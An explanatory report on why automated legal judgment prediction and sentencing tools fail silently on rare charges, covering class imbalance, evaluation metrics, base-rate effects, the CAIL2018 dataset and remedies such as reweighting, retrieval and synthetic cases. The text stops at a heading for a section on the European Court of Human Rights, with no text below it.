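# Reliability problems in automated sentencing and judgment prediction

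## How judgment prediction works and why rare provisions go wrong

Legal judgment prediction means predicting a court's decision from a description of the case. The prediction may cover the article of law that applies, the charge, the outcome or the length of the sentence. According to *A Survey on Legal Judgment Prediction* (Cui, Shen and colleagues, 2022), attempts go back to the 1950s, when researchers used 26 factual features to predict how the US Supreme Court would rule on the right to counsel. They fitted the model to 14 cases and tested it on 14 more. Courts have since put millions of judgments online, and neural networks that process text have largely replaced the early regression models. Malaysian judges have received sentence recommendations from one system, and Dutch probation officers have used another to estimate whether an offender will commit a new crime.

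These systems learn from past cases, which are spread unevenly across provisions and charges. A provision is a single article or section of law that a court may apply, and a charge is the offence that rests on one. A few provisions, such as those on theft, account for most of a criminal court's cases, while many others come up a few times a year or less. Statisticians call this class imbalance. In CAIL2018, a Chinese collection of criminal cases with 202 charges, the ten most common charges cover more than 79% of the cases and the ten least common about 0.12% (Zhong, Xiao and colleagues, 2018, *Overview of CAIL2018*).

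Here, a provision is rare when it has so few past cases that a model can neither learn it well nor be tested on it reliably. A system can score well over all cases and still fail on almost every case under a rare provision. Because its wrong answers look like its right ones, these errors are silent failures, meaning wrong outputs that trigger no warning and so give users no reason to check them.

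### What the models predict, and from what

CAIL2018 was also a competition, and much of the later research on criminal cases has followed its pattern. Competing models read the statement of facts in a judgment and predicted the relevant articles of law, the charges and the prison term in months. Outside criminal law, models usually predict the outcome, such as whether a civil court grants a plaintiff's plea in full, in part or not at all, or whether the European Court of Human Rights finds a violation.

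Sentences are harder to predict than charges. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to the many factors a judge weighs, such as the defendant's age and the sum of money involved, which a model must extract from the text. Newer models still show this gap. In *ChJGBench* (2026), a test of nine language models on Chinese cases, eight scored between 0.96 and 0.98 out of 1 on the charge and between 0.48 and 0.61 on the fine.

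The input is usually text, as in CAIL2018, but some systems take a form instead, with fields for details such as the weight of a drug or the number of previous convictions. A form includes only what its designers thought to ask about, so it may have no field for an unusual mitigating circumstance.

Text has a different weakness. Judges normally write the account of the facts after deciding the case, so its wording can give away the result. Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on scores in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*. They trained models on short summaries of UK Employment Tribunal claims. The summaries were supposed to leave out the result. Their best model scored 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to wins, losses and other outcomes, while legal experts who saw the same summaries scored about 0.51. A model trained only on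 200 three-word phrases that seemed to give the result away, such as "claimant failed to", scored 0.56, still above the experts.

Removing the phrases before training lowered the full model's score only slightly, from 0.623 to 0.616, so the model evidently had other signals to use. It is less clear whether those signals were legitimate. A language model had chosen the phrases, and two lawyers who checked a sample of 30 agreed with its choices only 53% and 67% of the time, so other giveaways may well have remained in the text.

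Criminal case data is also skewed toward guilt. Jeong and Lee (2026) point out in *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* that the facts in a criminal judgment largely follow the prosecution's account, and that the datasets contain very few acquittals. A model trained on this data has seen little of what an innocent defendant's case looks like.

A sentencing judge may also see a score from a reoffending tool, which estimates the chance that a person will commit a new offence within a set period, usually from a form with items such as age and criminal record. In *State v. Loomis* (2016) the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider such a score so long as it does not determine the sentence. The arithmetic of rare outcomes is the same for reoffending prediction and judgment prediction, but the two need different checks. Judgment prediction treats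 the court's decision as the right answer, so anyone can check a prediction on the day of judgment, although a model that copies past courts will also copy their mistakes. A reoffending prediction can be checked only years later, and only against offences that come to official notice. For a person in prison, it may be impossible to check at all.

### From a text to a probability

A classifier, the type of model behind most of these systems, turns the text or form into a list of numbers. From these it computes one score for each possible charge, *z*₁, *z*₂ and so on up to *z*ₖ, and converts the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax:

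*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / [exp(*z*₁) + … + exp(*z*ₖ)]

The model assigns each charge a positive probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. The system reports the charge with the highest probability and may show that probability to the user as its confidence. When several provisions can apply at once, the model usually makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each.

The model trains on past cases with known results. For each case, the training procedure computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right charge, and it adjusts the model to lower the average penalty. Every case counts equally in that average, so if 99 in 100 training cases concern one charge, 99 in 100 penalties do too.

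If the facts carried no information, the model would get the lowest average penalty by giving each charge a probability equal to its share of the training set, 99% for the common charge and 1% for the rare one. These shares are base rates, the proportions of cases in a given population that have a given outcome. The model starts from the base rates, and the facts of the case have to move its prediction away from them.

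### Measuring success when the outcome is rare

Suppose a provision applies in 50 of 10,000 cases, a base rate of 0.5%. Model A never predicts it. Model B finds 40 of the 50 true cases but also wrongly predicts the provision in 199 (2%) of the other 9,950.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True cases found | 0 | 40 |
| True cases missed | 50 | 10 |
| False alarms | 0 | 199 |
| Accuracy | 99.5% | 97.9% |
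| Recall | 0% | 80% |
| Precision | undefined | 17% |

Recall is the share of true instances that the model finds. Precision is the share of its positive answers that are right, which for Model B is 40 out of 239. Model A has the higher accuracy but is worthless for this provision. Model B could serve as a prompt to look something up, but basing decisions on it would be dangerous because about five out of six of its alerts are wrong. With so few true cases, its false-positive rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.1% before precision reached 80%.

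F1 combines precision and recall into one number, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Model B's F1 for this provision is 0.28. To score a model across many charges, micro-F1 pools all the cases, so every case counts equally, while macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of the individual charges, so every charge counts equally. If a court has 9,000 thefts, 950 frauds and 50 cases of a rare offence, a model that gets every theft and fraud right but labels all the rare cases as theft has a micro-F1 of 0.995. Its macro-F1 is only 0.67, because its F1 for the rare offence is zero, and that offence is one of only three charges. A large gap between the two scores is the quickest sign that a model is failing on rare charges, though it does not show which ones.

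Researchers sometimes address the problem by changing the test set. *LegalEvolver* (2026), which presents a system built on language models, samples its 3,000 test cases evenly across charges to reduce the influence of the common ones. This gives rare charges more weight in the results, but it inflates precision. On a test set where half the cases fall under the provision, Model B's 80% recall and 2% false-positive rate would give a precision of 98%, compared with 17% in the court described above. Precision depends on the base rate, so a figure from a balanced test is a poor guide to how many alerts would be correct in a real court.

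The CAIL2018 competition scored predicted prison terms by how close they were to the actual terms. It added one month to each term and compared the logarithms. A difference of up to 0.2 earned full marks, and larger differences earned less, in steps. With natural logarithms, a prediction of 146 months for a defendant who received 120 still earns full marks, although it is more than two years too long. A system can therefore score highly while making errors that would matter a great deal to the defendant.

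The last measure, calibration, is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of the predictions to which a model gives 80%, about 80% should be correct. The usual summary, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across bins, with more weight for fuller bins. Common charges make up most of the predictions, so the average error can be low even when the probabilities for a rare charge are far off. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) therefore separates calibration of a model's top answer from calibration class by class. Even good classwise calibration does not ensure that a model can identify the cases where a rare provision applies. A model that gave our provision a probability of 0.5% in every one of the 10,000 cases would be perfectly calibrated for it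 but would never predict it.

### How skewed data favours the common charge

Bayes' rule, in its odds form, shows what the skew does to a single case:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior odds measure how much more common one charge is than another, before anyone looks at the facts. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the facts favour one charge over the other. Multiplying the two gives the posterior odds.

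Take two similar charges, one common and one rare, with 99 training cases of the common charge for each case of the rare one. The prior odds are 99:1 in favour of the common charge. Now a case comes in whose facts favour the rare charge 20:1, meaning that facts like these turn up 20 times as often among cases of the rare charge as among cases of the common one. Seen from the side of the common charge, the likelihood ratio is 1/20:

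posterior odds (common : rare) = 1/20 × 99 = 4.95

Odds of 4.95 to 1 correspond to a probability of 4.95/5.95, so the model assigns the common charge a probability of about 83% even though the facts clearly favour the rare one. The rare charge would come out ahead only if the facts favoured it by more than 99 to 1.

Standard training aims at this result. *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) explains that an ideally trained model's softmax output for each class is proportional to the likelihood of the facts under that class times the class's share of the training set. The 83% is also well calibrated, because about 83% of cases with such facts in that court do end in the common charge. The remaining 17% get the wrong recommendation.

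If the same facts come before a specialist court where the rare charge makes up 20% of cases, the prior odds are only 4:1 for the common charge. The posterior odds for the common charge are then 4 × 1/20 = 0.2, or 5:1 for the rare charge. The correct prediction is now the rare charge, with a probability of about 83%. A model trained on the general court's cases will still give the common charge 83%, because its parameters reflect that court's base rate.

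Anyone who knows both sets of base rates can easily correct the probabilities. The method in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (Sipka, Sulc and Matas, 2021) multiplies each probability by the class's new share divided by its old share, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Here the common charge's probability becomes 0.832 × 0.80/0.99 = 0.672, and the rare charge's becomes 0.168 × 0.20/0.01 = 3.36. After rescaling, the rare charge has the correct probability of 83%. Developers can also address the imbalance earlier, for instance by showing the model rare cases more often during training.

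The rule assumes that cases of a given charge look the same in both courts, which may fail if the specialist court writes up its facts differently. It also does not correct errors in the likelihood ratio the model learned. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025), a paper on medical prediction, notes that an error in the log odds keeps its size when the base rate changes. If the model had seen too few rare cases and put the ratio at 5:1 when it should be 20:1, it would give the rare charge only 56%, even with the specialist court's base rate.

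### What a court asks

A court decides whether the facts satisfy each element of the offence, and if they do, it makes no difference that the last such case was ten years ago. How often a charge is brought is still a sensible guide for some purposes, and a lawyer who knows only some of the facts and wants to forecast what a court will probably do should take it into account. But once the facts are established, how common an offence is has no bearing on whether this defendant committed it. A model that multiplies by the prior, the base rate of each charge, produces the kind of forecast the lawyer wants, but its output may reach a judge who has to decide whether the facts satisfy the offence.

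An, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Do Charge Prediction Models Learn Legal Theory?*, tested how far models respond to the elements of a crime. The theory that Chinese criminal courts mostly follow requires four: a responsible person, a protected interest, a harmful act and a guilty state of mind. The researchers deleted every sentence about one element from real case descriptions and reran five models. A model that checked the elements should have switched to "innocent". BERT, a widely used language model, kept its original charge in 92% of cases without the sentences about the person, and in 70% without those about the act. All five models kept the charge more than half the time, whichever element was missing.

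A reader who is told nothing about the defendant's age will reasonably assume an adult, so keeping the charge in that part of the test is defensible. Keeping it when the act is removed is much harder to justify. The researchers also found that the probability of innocence rose when an element was removed, but not by enough to change the verdict. Prior odds that strongly favor guilt would produce this pattern. The team added 462 truly innocent cases to the data and put half of them in the training set, where all the other cases were convictions. A model trained on that mix can respond correctly to evidence of innocence and still predict "guilty".

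### Three sources of silent failure

Errors on rare provisions arise most obviously because the model has seen too few cases to learn what distinguishes the offence, so it predicts the common charge instead. The same problem can occur within a common charge. An and colleagues took 200 cases of forcible seizure, a Chinese offence close to robbery, and added that the defendant had a weapon, which turns the offence into robbery. BERT kept the original charge in only 14.5% of cases when the weapon was a knife, but in 88% when it was a baton. The law treats the two weapons alike, and robbery is not a rare charge. But the baton wording was rare, and the model had apparently learned the word "knife" instead of the legal rule. A defendant facing a common charge on unusual facts therefore runs the same risk as one facing a rare charge.

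The same shortage also makes the problem hard to detect in testing. The evenly sampled test in *LegalEvolver* has 3,000 cases across 201 charges, or about 15 per charge. A model that got all 15 cases for a charge right could still have a true error rate of up to 18% on that charge, at the 95% confidence level.

Distribution shift occurs when the cases on which people use a system differ from the cases on which developers built it. *Shift Happens* (2021) lists the main kinds. The share of cases in each class may change, as in the specialist court. The inputs may change while the relation between facts and outcome stays the same, as when another court describes its facts in a different style. The relation itself may also change, as when the legislature amends the statute. A model's output gives no sign of any of these changes, because the model converts any input into probabilities that add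 up to 1.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *PROSE*, built pairs of Chinese case descriptions. One description in each pair supported a charge, and the other changed a single decisive condition so that the charge no longer held. They then fine-tuned two language models on these pairs, training them further on this one task. On new pairs from the same collection, both models reached a macro-F1 of about 0.99. On descriptions derived from two other collections, accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing, since half of those descriptions supported the charge. Nearly all the errors were in the same direction, with the models wrongly upholding the charge in 94% to 97% of the descriptions that did not support it. The models also strongly favoured guilt when the text contained only the accusation and no facts. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models had learned a shortcut specific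 to the way the pairs were made. The second test drew on only 270 source cases, but a drop this large can be detected without a large sample.

Jeong and Lee found something similar with a model that other researchers had fine-tuned on Chinese cases, including artificial innocent cases that a computer had made by rewriting convictions. The model wrongly convicted 9% of the innocent defendants in test cases of that type, but 83% of the defendants in real acquittals from South Korean courts. The original test did not reveal this problem, though the comparison cannot show whether the change of country or the change from artificial to real cases did more to cause it.

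Software can implement a sound method incorrectly even when there is enough data and the court has not changed. Someone may have typed a wrong coefficient, mapped a field to the wrong variable, or used a base rate from another population, and the output will still be a plausible number.

In *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026), Saka, who works for the legal technology company JudicialMind, had two language models score the paragraphs of 200 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, half with a violation and half without. A formula then combined the scores using the base rate of the court's full training data, where 89.8% of cases end in a violation, rather than the sample's 50%. Expected calibration error rose from 0.16 to 0.46 with one language model and from 0.21 to 0.46 with the other. With a plain average of the same scores, the error stayed at 0.16 or below.

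Saka attributes the fault to a wrong base rate. The formula also treated each of some 20 paragraphs as independent evidence, which tends to exaggerate confidence, and the comparison with a plain average does not separate the two causes. Comparing the stated probabilities with actual results exposed the fault, but checking only how well the system ranked cases would have missed it. With one of the models, the chance that a violation case scores higher than a case without one fell only from 0.83 to 0.82.

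### The case for such tools

One argument for judgment prediction is that it could save lawyers time. Cui and colleagues cite 38 million pending cases in India at the end of 2021, and lawyers in Louisiana who handle up to 50 cases a day, which leaves them one to five minutes to prepare each. A system that finds the likely provisions and comparable sentences in seconds could give those lawyers a better start.

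The other argument is consistency. Two people who did the same thing in the same circumstances should receive similar sentences, but judges differ in severity. A fixed model gives the same answer to the same input, whoever the judge is. This is an advantage where cases are frequent and alike. But fairness also requires courts to treat different cases differently, and a model that misclassifies a rare offence as a common one will do so for every defendant in that position.

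It therefore matters whether a system can abstain, meaning that it declines to give a recommendation when it has too little evidence. *The Craft of Selective Prediction* (Santosh, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual method. The system computes a confidence for each prediction, for example the highest softmax probability, and passes the case to a human when the confidence falls below a threshold. Raising the threshold produces fewer answers and, if the confidence scores are reliable, fewer errors among them. In the paper's tests on human rights cases, larger models were more accurate but tended to be overconfident. The largest model's confidence was less reliable for rarely violated articles than for frequently violated ones.

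A better-tuned rule can bring substantial gains. Saka's final system was 96.8% accurate on the cases it decided alone, and it sent 96.3% of its would-be errors to a human, leaving unreviewed errors in 0.5% of all cases. These figures imply that it decided only about one case in six alone, so it saved only a modest amount of time.

A confidence threshold does not help with the error in the odds example, because the model gave the wrong charge 83%, which would pass a threshold of 80%. The human reader then has to catch the error, but is subject to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. An 83% score looks the same whether the charge is right or wrong, and a lawyer with five minutes for the file has little reason to look up a provision missing from the system's output.

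## Chinese criminal charges: the CAIL2018 dataset

Researchers have tried many ways to improve predictions of rare charges on CAIL2018, the collection of Chinese judgments used in the 2018 competition, and on datasets built like it. Their scores need careful reading because the rarest charges were removed from the data before training.

### How the dataset lost its rarest charges

To build CAIL2018, Xiao, Zhong and colleagues (2018) started with 5,730,302 criminal documents from China Judgments Online, the website where the Supreme People's Court publishes rulings. They kept only judgments, discarding documents such as notices and conciliation statements. They then extracted the correct answers for models to learn by running regular expressions (search patterns that match set phrases) over the part of each judgment that gives the result.

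CAIL2018 excludes every case with more than one defendant, because such cases are much harder to predict. It also excludes charges and articles with fewer than 30 cases, such as the charges of insulting the national flag and jailbreak. The first 102 articles of the Criminal Law are left out as well, because they do not relate to specific charges. The remaining dataset has 2,676,075 cases, 202 charges and 183 articles.

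Even the ten rarest of these charges average about 320 cases each, or about 3,200 in total (0.12% of all cases). CAIL2018 excludes the truly rare offences, those with fewer than 30 cases, so a model trained only on it has no examples of them. It also leaves out people whom prosecutors decided not to charge, since their cases never reach judgment. *The Cases LJP Never Sees* (2026) proposes extending legal judgment prediction (LJP) to include the prosecutor's decision.

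Many later studies filtered the dataset further. In *Distinguish Confusion in Legal Judgment Prediction via Revised Relation Knowledge*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) followed earlier work in keeping only charges and articles with at least 100 cases. They also removed cases with several charges or several articles. This left 130 of the 202 charges in the larger of their two versions of CAIL2018, which has about 1.77 million cases, and 119 in the smaller, which has about 128,000. The threshold varies between datasets, and a survey by Cui and colleagues lists cut-offs of 10, 30, 80 and 100 cases. The results of two papers on charge prediction may therefore cover quite different sets of offences.

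These counts are hard to reconcile with the 0.12%. If the ten rarest charges average 320 cases, each of the other 192 must have at least that many in the full collection, and a version two-thirds the size should not have 72 charges with fewer than 100 cases. Perhaps the rare charges mostly occur together with others, so removing cases with several charges removed many of theirs. Otherwise the published figure understates the skew.

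The filter raises macro-F1 because the average covers only the charges that remain. The best model in the study by Xu and colleagues reached 0.91 on the 130 charges in the larger version of the dataset. If it were used on cases covering all 202 charges, it would score zero on the 72 missing ones, because a classifier can predict only the charges it has an output for. Its macro-F1 would then be about 0.91 × 130/202 = 0.59. Accuracy would hardly change, since so few cases involve the missing charges. The model would assign a different charge, with a probability, to a defendant who had committed one of the missing offences.

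Language models generate the charge as text, so in principle they could name a charge missing from the dataset's list. *GLARE* (Yang, Deng and Dou, 2025) tested several such models on CAIL2018, but its scoring procedure replaced any charge outside the list with the most similar charge on it.

Results from two convolutional neural networks suggest how much the choice of charges matters. Xiao, Zhong and colleagues trained theirs on all 202 charges. It was 97.6% accurate, but its macro-recall was 21.4%, meaning that it found on average about a fifth of the cases under each charge. An older method based on word counts was less accurate, at 94.0%, but had a macro-recall of 56.2%. Xu and colleagues trained their network on 130 charges, and it was 95.7% accurate with a macro-recall of 79.0%. The two networks also differed in their training and their test cases, so the choice of charges may not explain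 the whole difference. Judged by accuracy alone, the network trained on all 202 charges would rank first, although it missed most cases under rare charges.

BERT, the language model that often kept its charge when An and colleagues deleted an element of the crime, has by now gone through at least four tests on versions of CAIL2018:

| Test | Charges | Test cases | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
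| Xu and colleagues, larger version | 130 | 185,120, skewed | 97.1% | 0.89 |
| Xu and colleagues, smaller version | 119 | 26,749, skewed | 87.5% | 0.86 |
| Yang and colleagues | 190 | 1,000, sampled evenly across charges | 85.8% | 0.83 |
| *LegalEvolver* | up to 201 | 1,000, sampled evenly across charges | 76.4% | 0.69 |

The amount of training data also differs between the rows, so the table does not isolate any one cause. It does show that BERT's accuracy on CAIL2018 can range from 76% to 97%. The two evenly sampled tests have only about five cases per charge, enough for a reasonable average but too few to measure how well the model handles a particular offence.

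### The gap between the averages

CAIL2018 contains no civil cases, and its statements of facts are much shorter than those in real files. In *Lawformer*, Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2021) therefore built a second collection, CAIL-Long, with criminal and civil cases of realistic length. BERT reached a micro-F1 of 0.948 and a macro-F1 of 0.682 in predicting criminal charges. In predicting which articles of law apply in civil cases, its scores were 0.617 and 0.316.

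BERT accepts at most 512 tokens (roughly characters in Chinese), while the average criminal case in CAIL-Long has 917. The researchers' own model, Lawformer, accepts thousands, but it raised the macro-F1 only to 0.721 on charges and 0.330 on civil articles, so cutting off the text had not been the main problem. Xiao, Hu and colleagues call the overall results unsatisfactory. It is unclear how much data the models learned from, because the paper gives the number of criminal cases as 1,129,053 in the text and 115,849 in a table.

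The 2018 competition had shown the same pattern. Among the eleven teams in the results published by Zhong and colleagues, micro-F1 on charges ranged from 0.937 to 0.962 and macro-F1 from 0.755 to 0.836. The teams differed little on the common charges. The competition's score was the mean of the two measures, so every team had a reason to work on the rare charges.

### Prison terms

Xiao, Hu and colleagues measured errors in prison terms with the same difference of logarithms that the 2018 competition used. The average difference was 1.286 for BERT and 1.264 for Lawformer. With natural logarithms, a difference of 1.286 means that the prediction is off by a factor of about 3.6. For a defendant who received 12 months, the prediction would be either about 46 months or less than 3 months. Under the competition's rules, any difference above 1 earned no marks.

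Other researchers divide the possible terms into intervals and ask the model to pick one. With eleven intervals, the best models in the tests by Xu and colleagues chose correctly in 64.7% of cases in the larger version of CAIL2018 and 44.4% in the smaller. Xu and colleagues left prison terms out of their separate test on rare categories because every interval had more than 200 cases. But an interval such as one to two years may contain many thefts and hardly any cases of a given rare offence. A model could then predict terms well for theft and badly for the rare offence, and the average over intervals would not show the difference. Yang and colleagues left out sentencing because they considered it subjective and unsuited to current language models.

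### Giving rare cases more weight

The simplest remedies change how much each training case counts. According to Zhong and colleagues, competition teams most often repeated cases of rare charges (oversampling) or dropped cases of common ones (undersampling). Others changed the training penalty, which is normally −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives the correct charge. Reweighting multiplies this penalty by a factor α that is larger for rare charges, for example inversely proportional to the number of cases with that charge.

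Focal loss, which Lin and colleagues first proposed for detecting objects in images, adds a second factor:

FL(*p*) = −α (1 − *p*)^γ log *p*

The exponent γ is adjustable and often set to 2. When the model is confident of the right answer, 1 − *p* is close to zero and the penalty almost disappears, but when the model is wrong, the factor is close to 1 and the penalty stays nearly the same.

Suppose a training set has 1,000 thefts, for each of which the model assigns the right charge a probability of 95%, and one rare case, for which it assigns the right charge only 10%. Under the ordinary penalty, the thefts contribute 1,000 × 0.051 = 51 and the rare case 2.3, so the thefts dominate training even though the model has little left to learn from them. With γ = 2 and α = 1, the thefts contribute 0.13 in total and the rare case 1.9.

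This gives rare cases more influence on training, but it adds no information about the offence, and a network can memorise a handful of examples. If α is inversely proportional to frequency, the model trains as though all charges were equally common. Its probabilities for rare charges will then be too high for a real court unless they are corrected for the court's base rates, as described earlier. Focal loss also gives more weight to cases that are hard to predict because they are mislabelled, and CAIL2018 probably contains some, since its labels come from automatic pattern matching.

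The gain on rare charges from resampling and focal loss is hard to establish. Zhong and colleagues list both among the tricks that helped, but give no scores with and without them. *SECaps* (2018), which Cui and colleagues cite as a focal-loss method for charges with few cases, also introduced a new kind of network, so a better score does not show how much focal loss contributed.

### Teaching the model what separates similar offences

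In Chinese law, an official who takes a bribe commits an offence under Article 385, and a company employee who takes one commits an offence under Article 163. The two articles read almost alike, and so do the facts of the cases, except for whether the person works for the state.

In a 2018 paper, Hu and colleagues defined ten distinguishing attributes of this kind by hand. Their model learns to predict the attributes and the charge together from the facts of a case. It learns to recognise an attribute from cases under common charges, and can then use that knowledge on a rare charge with the same attribute. Xu and colleagues describe and retest this method.

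The test set for this method, Criminal-S, comes from a collection of about 77,000 cases covering the 149 charges with more than ten cases each. On the 49 least frequent charges, a standard recurrent network had a macro-F1 of 0.33 and the attribute model 0.50. On the 49 most frequent, the scores were 0.83 and 0.85. The attributes helped most on the rare charges, but the model still scored far lower on them than on the common ones.

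On the smaller version of CAIL2018, where every charge has at least 100 cases, the attribute model lost its advantage, scoring 0.816 on charges against the recurrent network's 0.821. It did worse than the network on prison terms, at 0.27 against 0.31, which might be expected because its attributes were chosen to tell charges apart. Experts would also have to define and label new attributes for every other legal system.

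LADAN, an earlier model by Xu and colleagues, finds the confusable articles automatically. It links any two articles whose wording is similar enough to pass a threshold, and the linked articles form groups. A step called graph distillation then compares each article with its neighbours in the group and extracts what sets it apart. An ordinary graph network would instead blend each article with its neighbours, making similar articles even harder to distinguish. Graph distillation produces one vector per group, a list of numbers that represents the distinctions within it. The model reads the facts once to choose a group, then again using that group's vector to focus on the words that matter for it, such as the defendant's job.

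LADAN's groups come from the text of the law, but skewed data can create confusions that the text does not suggest. If the training set has many cases of taking bribes and few of giving them, a model may label givers as takers, although the statute separates the two clearly. D-LADAN, the 2024 version, tries to detect such confusions during training. A classifier has a set of weights for each article, and when two articles have similar weights, the model is treating them as similar. After every training step, D-LADAN updates a running record *M* with the current weights *W*:

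*M*(new) = 0.9 × *M*(old) + 0.1 × *W*

It applies a weighted form of the distillation step to articles that look similar in this record, then uses the result to process the facts a third time.

On the 49 least frequent charges in Criminal-S, LADAN had a macro-F1 of 0.5102 and D-LADAN 0.5918. On the 49 most frequent, both scored about 0.89. To four decimal places, 0.5102 is 25/49 and 0.5918 is 29/49, which would be expected if each of the 49 charges scored either 0 or 1, as happens when a charge has a single test case. That is plausible because the test set holds a tenth of the data, so a charge with 11 to 20 cases would have one or two in it. If so, D-LADAN got four more charges right than LADAN, which could be due to chance.

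D-LADAN's method also helps less with a better base model and more data. With BERT as the text encoder, adding the method raises macro-F1 over all 149 charges from 0.740 to 0.762 on Criminal-S, but only from 0.842 to 0.849 on the largest of the three Criminal datasets.

### Looking up the law

Retrieval methods let a language model look up unfamiliar offences. In Yang and colleagues' system, GLARE, the model first generates candidate charges. A module then adds similar charges from the same chapter of the Criminal Law and from other chapters, as well as charges that often occur together with the candidates. Next, the system fetches five past cases with similar facts, each with an explanation, written in advance by a language model, of why the charge fits and the alternatives do not. If a definition or threshold is still missing, the model searches the web for official interpretations, repeating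 the search as needed.

Yang and colleagues separately tested what they call difficult charges. On these charges in CAIL2018, the language model QwQ-32B had a macro-F1 of 0.570 with no outside help, 0.655 with similar past cases but no explanations, and 0.757 with all of GLARE. This is the largest gain on hard charges among the retrieval results here, but the group mixes charges that have fewer than 100 cases with charges that are easy to confuse, such as snatching and robbery, which is a common charge. The gain on rare charges alone could be larger or smaller.

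GLARE still did worse on the difficult charges than on the full test, where it scored 0.886. It also depends heavily on precedents. When the researchers removed the past cases and their explanations, accuracy on charges fell from 89.7% to 80.0%, while removing either of the other two modules barely lowered it. The past cases come from the training data of the research datasets, which by definition contains few cases for a rare charge. Yang and colleagues found that simple retrieval often failed to find relevant precedents for these charges.

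The choice of language model matters too. In *LegalEvolver*'s tests, GLARE running on Qwen3-8B, a model about a quarter the size of QwQ-32B, had a macro-F1 of 0.682 on charges. BERT, a much smaller and older model that uses no sources, scored 0.687 after training on the task.

### Inventing rare cases

A language model can write more cases when courts produce too few. In *ASP2LJ*, Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) picked articles of Chinese law at random, which gave rarely used articles the same chance as common ones. They had GPT-4o write a case for them, with facts, the plaintiff's claims and the defendant's reply but no judgment, and discarded cases that GPT-4o rated as too simple or odd. Law students then checked the cases, and nearly all of a sample of 500 passed as correct, realistic and reasonable.

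Two language models use the invented cases to practise arguing as opposing lawyers, and an evaluator scores each speech so that the models can learn from their best and worst attempts. In a real case, the trained models argue first. A model acting as judge, which is not trained directly on the invented cases, decides after reading the debate and retrieving relevant law.

Chang and colleagues collected 120 real cases of rare types, some criminal and some civil, to test the system. The system scored 0.850 on charges, compared with 0.835 for GPT-4 and 0.759 for the underlying model, Qwen1.5-7B. Even if all 120 cases were criminal, the lead over GPT-4 would be about two cases. The lead over the underlying model is larger, but it reflects the debate and retrieval as well as the invented cases. A rival system that used debate and retrieval without invented cases scored 0.826.

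The system scored 0.161 on prison terms for the same cases, while GPT-4 scored 0.439. A judge could therefore get the right charge and a badly wrong sentence from the same output. The system's search tool also found only 75.8% of the articles it should have, even within the first 1,000 results.

Invented cases may also follow the statute more closely than real ones do, because GPT-4o writes the facts from the text of an article. The model that Jeong and Lee tested had learned from artificial acquittals, and it convicted most defendants who had been acquitted in real cases. The students' check that a case is realistic does not rule out this kind of problem, since each case can seem plausible on its own while the whole set shares a telltale pattern that a model will learn.

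### Results in 2026

State-of-the-art performance on evenly sampled cases is still modest. *LegalEvolver*, published in November 2026, trains a language model to write better search queries. Its example is a defendant who borrows someone's phone and runs off with it. The charge is fraud if the victim meant to hand over the phone for good and theft if the victim only meant to lend it, so a search that returns the definition of fraud does not settle the case. Models often settle on one charge early and then keep searching for support for it.

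The trained system got 79.4% of charges right on CAIL2018, with a macro-F1 of 0.719. This was a large improvement over its base model, which scored 56.9% and 0.346 without training or search, but only a small one over BERT, which scored 76.4% and 0.687. The system chose the right prison term in 22.1% of cases, compared with 19.2% for BERT and between 3.6% and 10.5% for language models that answered without training or search.

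Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JPO*, report a much higher charge score, a macro-F1 of 0.90 on 30,000 cases from CAIL2018. They trained language models on about 240,000 judgments from 2024 to 2026 because they doubted that CAIL2018 still reflects current cases and legal language. The models' strong performance on the older cases is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence about rare charges because the paper's main results give one average per dataset without separating charges by frequency.

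Kang and colleagues score predicted prison terms as exp(−3 × relative error), and their best model reached 0.52 on CAIL2018. A prediction that is 22% off gets that score. Because the score falls more slowly as errors grow, the average error must be at least 22%, and a few very large errors could push it well above that without changing the score much.

Their training method can also reintroduce a bias towards common articles. Part of the model's reward depends on whether the cited articles are likely given the facts, according to a simple statistical model called naive Bayes. Naive Bayes multiplies by each article's share of the training cases, so this part of the reward favours common articles over rare ones when the facts are ambiguous. Three-quarters of the total reward depends on the correct result and its format, which limits the effect, but nobody would notice it without scores for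 individual articles.

Both 2026 systems use models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, so their results are weak evidence of what the strongest current models could do with the same search tools.

### Sentence recommendations and deviation warnings in court

Some Chinese courts use software that suggests a sentence from similar past cases, or warns a judge whose draft sentence departs from them. One ranked team in the 2018 competition had a name that identifies it as the developers of the Anhui High Court's similar-case guidance. Zhong and colleagues report that it scored a micro-F1 of 0.950 and a macro-F1 of 0.803 on charges, and 72.2 points out of 100 on prison terms. The published results do not include scores for individual charges, so a judge in Anhui could not have learned from them which offences the model handled badly. The competition entry also does not show which model, if any,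 the court later used.

Deviation warnings depend on an estimate of the normal sentence for each charge, and for a rare charge that estimate is based on very few cases. Kang and colleagues use a similar calculation in training, fitting a bell curve to the past sentences for each charge and giving a higher reward to predictions near its peak.

Suppose a court builds a warning system on this principle that flags any sentence more than two standard deviations from the average. For one rare offence it has five past sentences, of 10, 11, 13, 14 and 60 months. The average is 21.6 months and the standard deviation 21.5, so the system accepts anything up to about 65 months, including a four-year sentence. Without the 60-month case, the limit would be about 16 months and the four-year sentence would trigger a warning.

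If the software misclassifies a rare offence as a common one, it compares the judge's sentence with the curve for the wrong charge. It may then warn against a correct sentence or miss an excessive one. Before relying on the warnings, a court could run the system on past judgments that appeal courts upheld and count, for each charge, how many trigger a warning and how many the system assigns to the wrong charge.

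## The European Court of Human Rights: test sets unlike the court's real caseload

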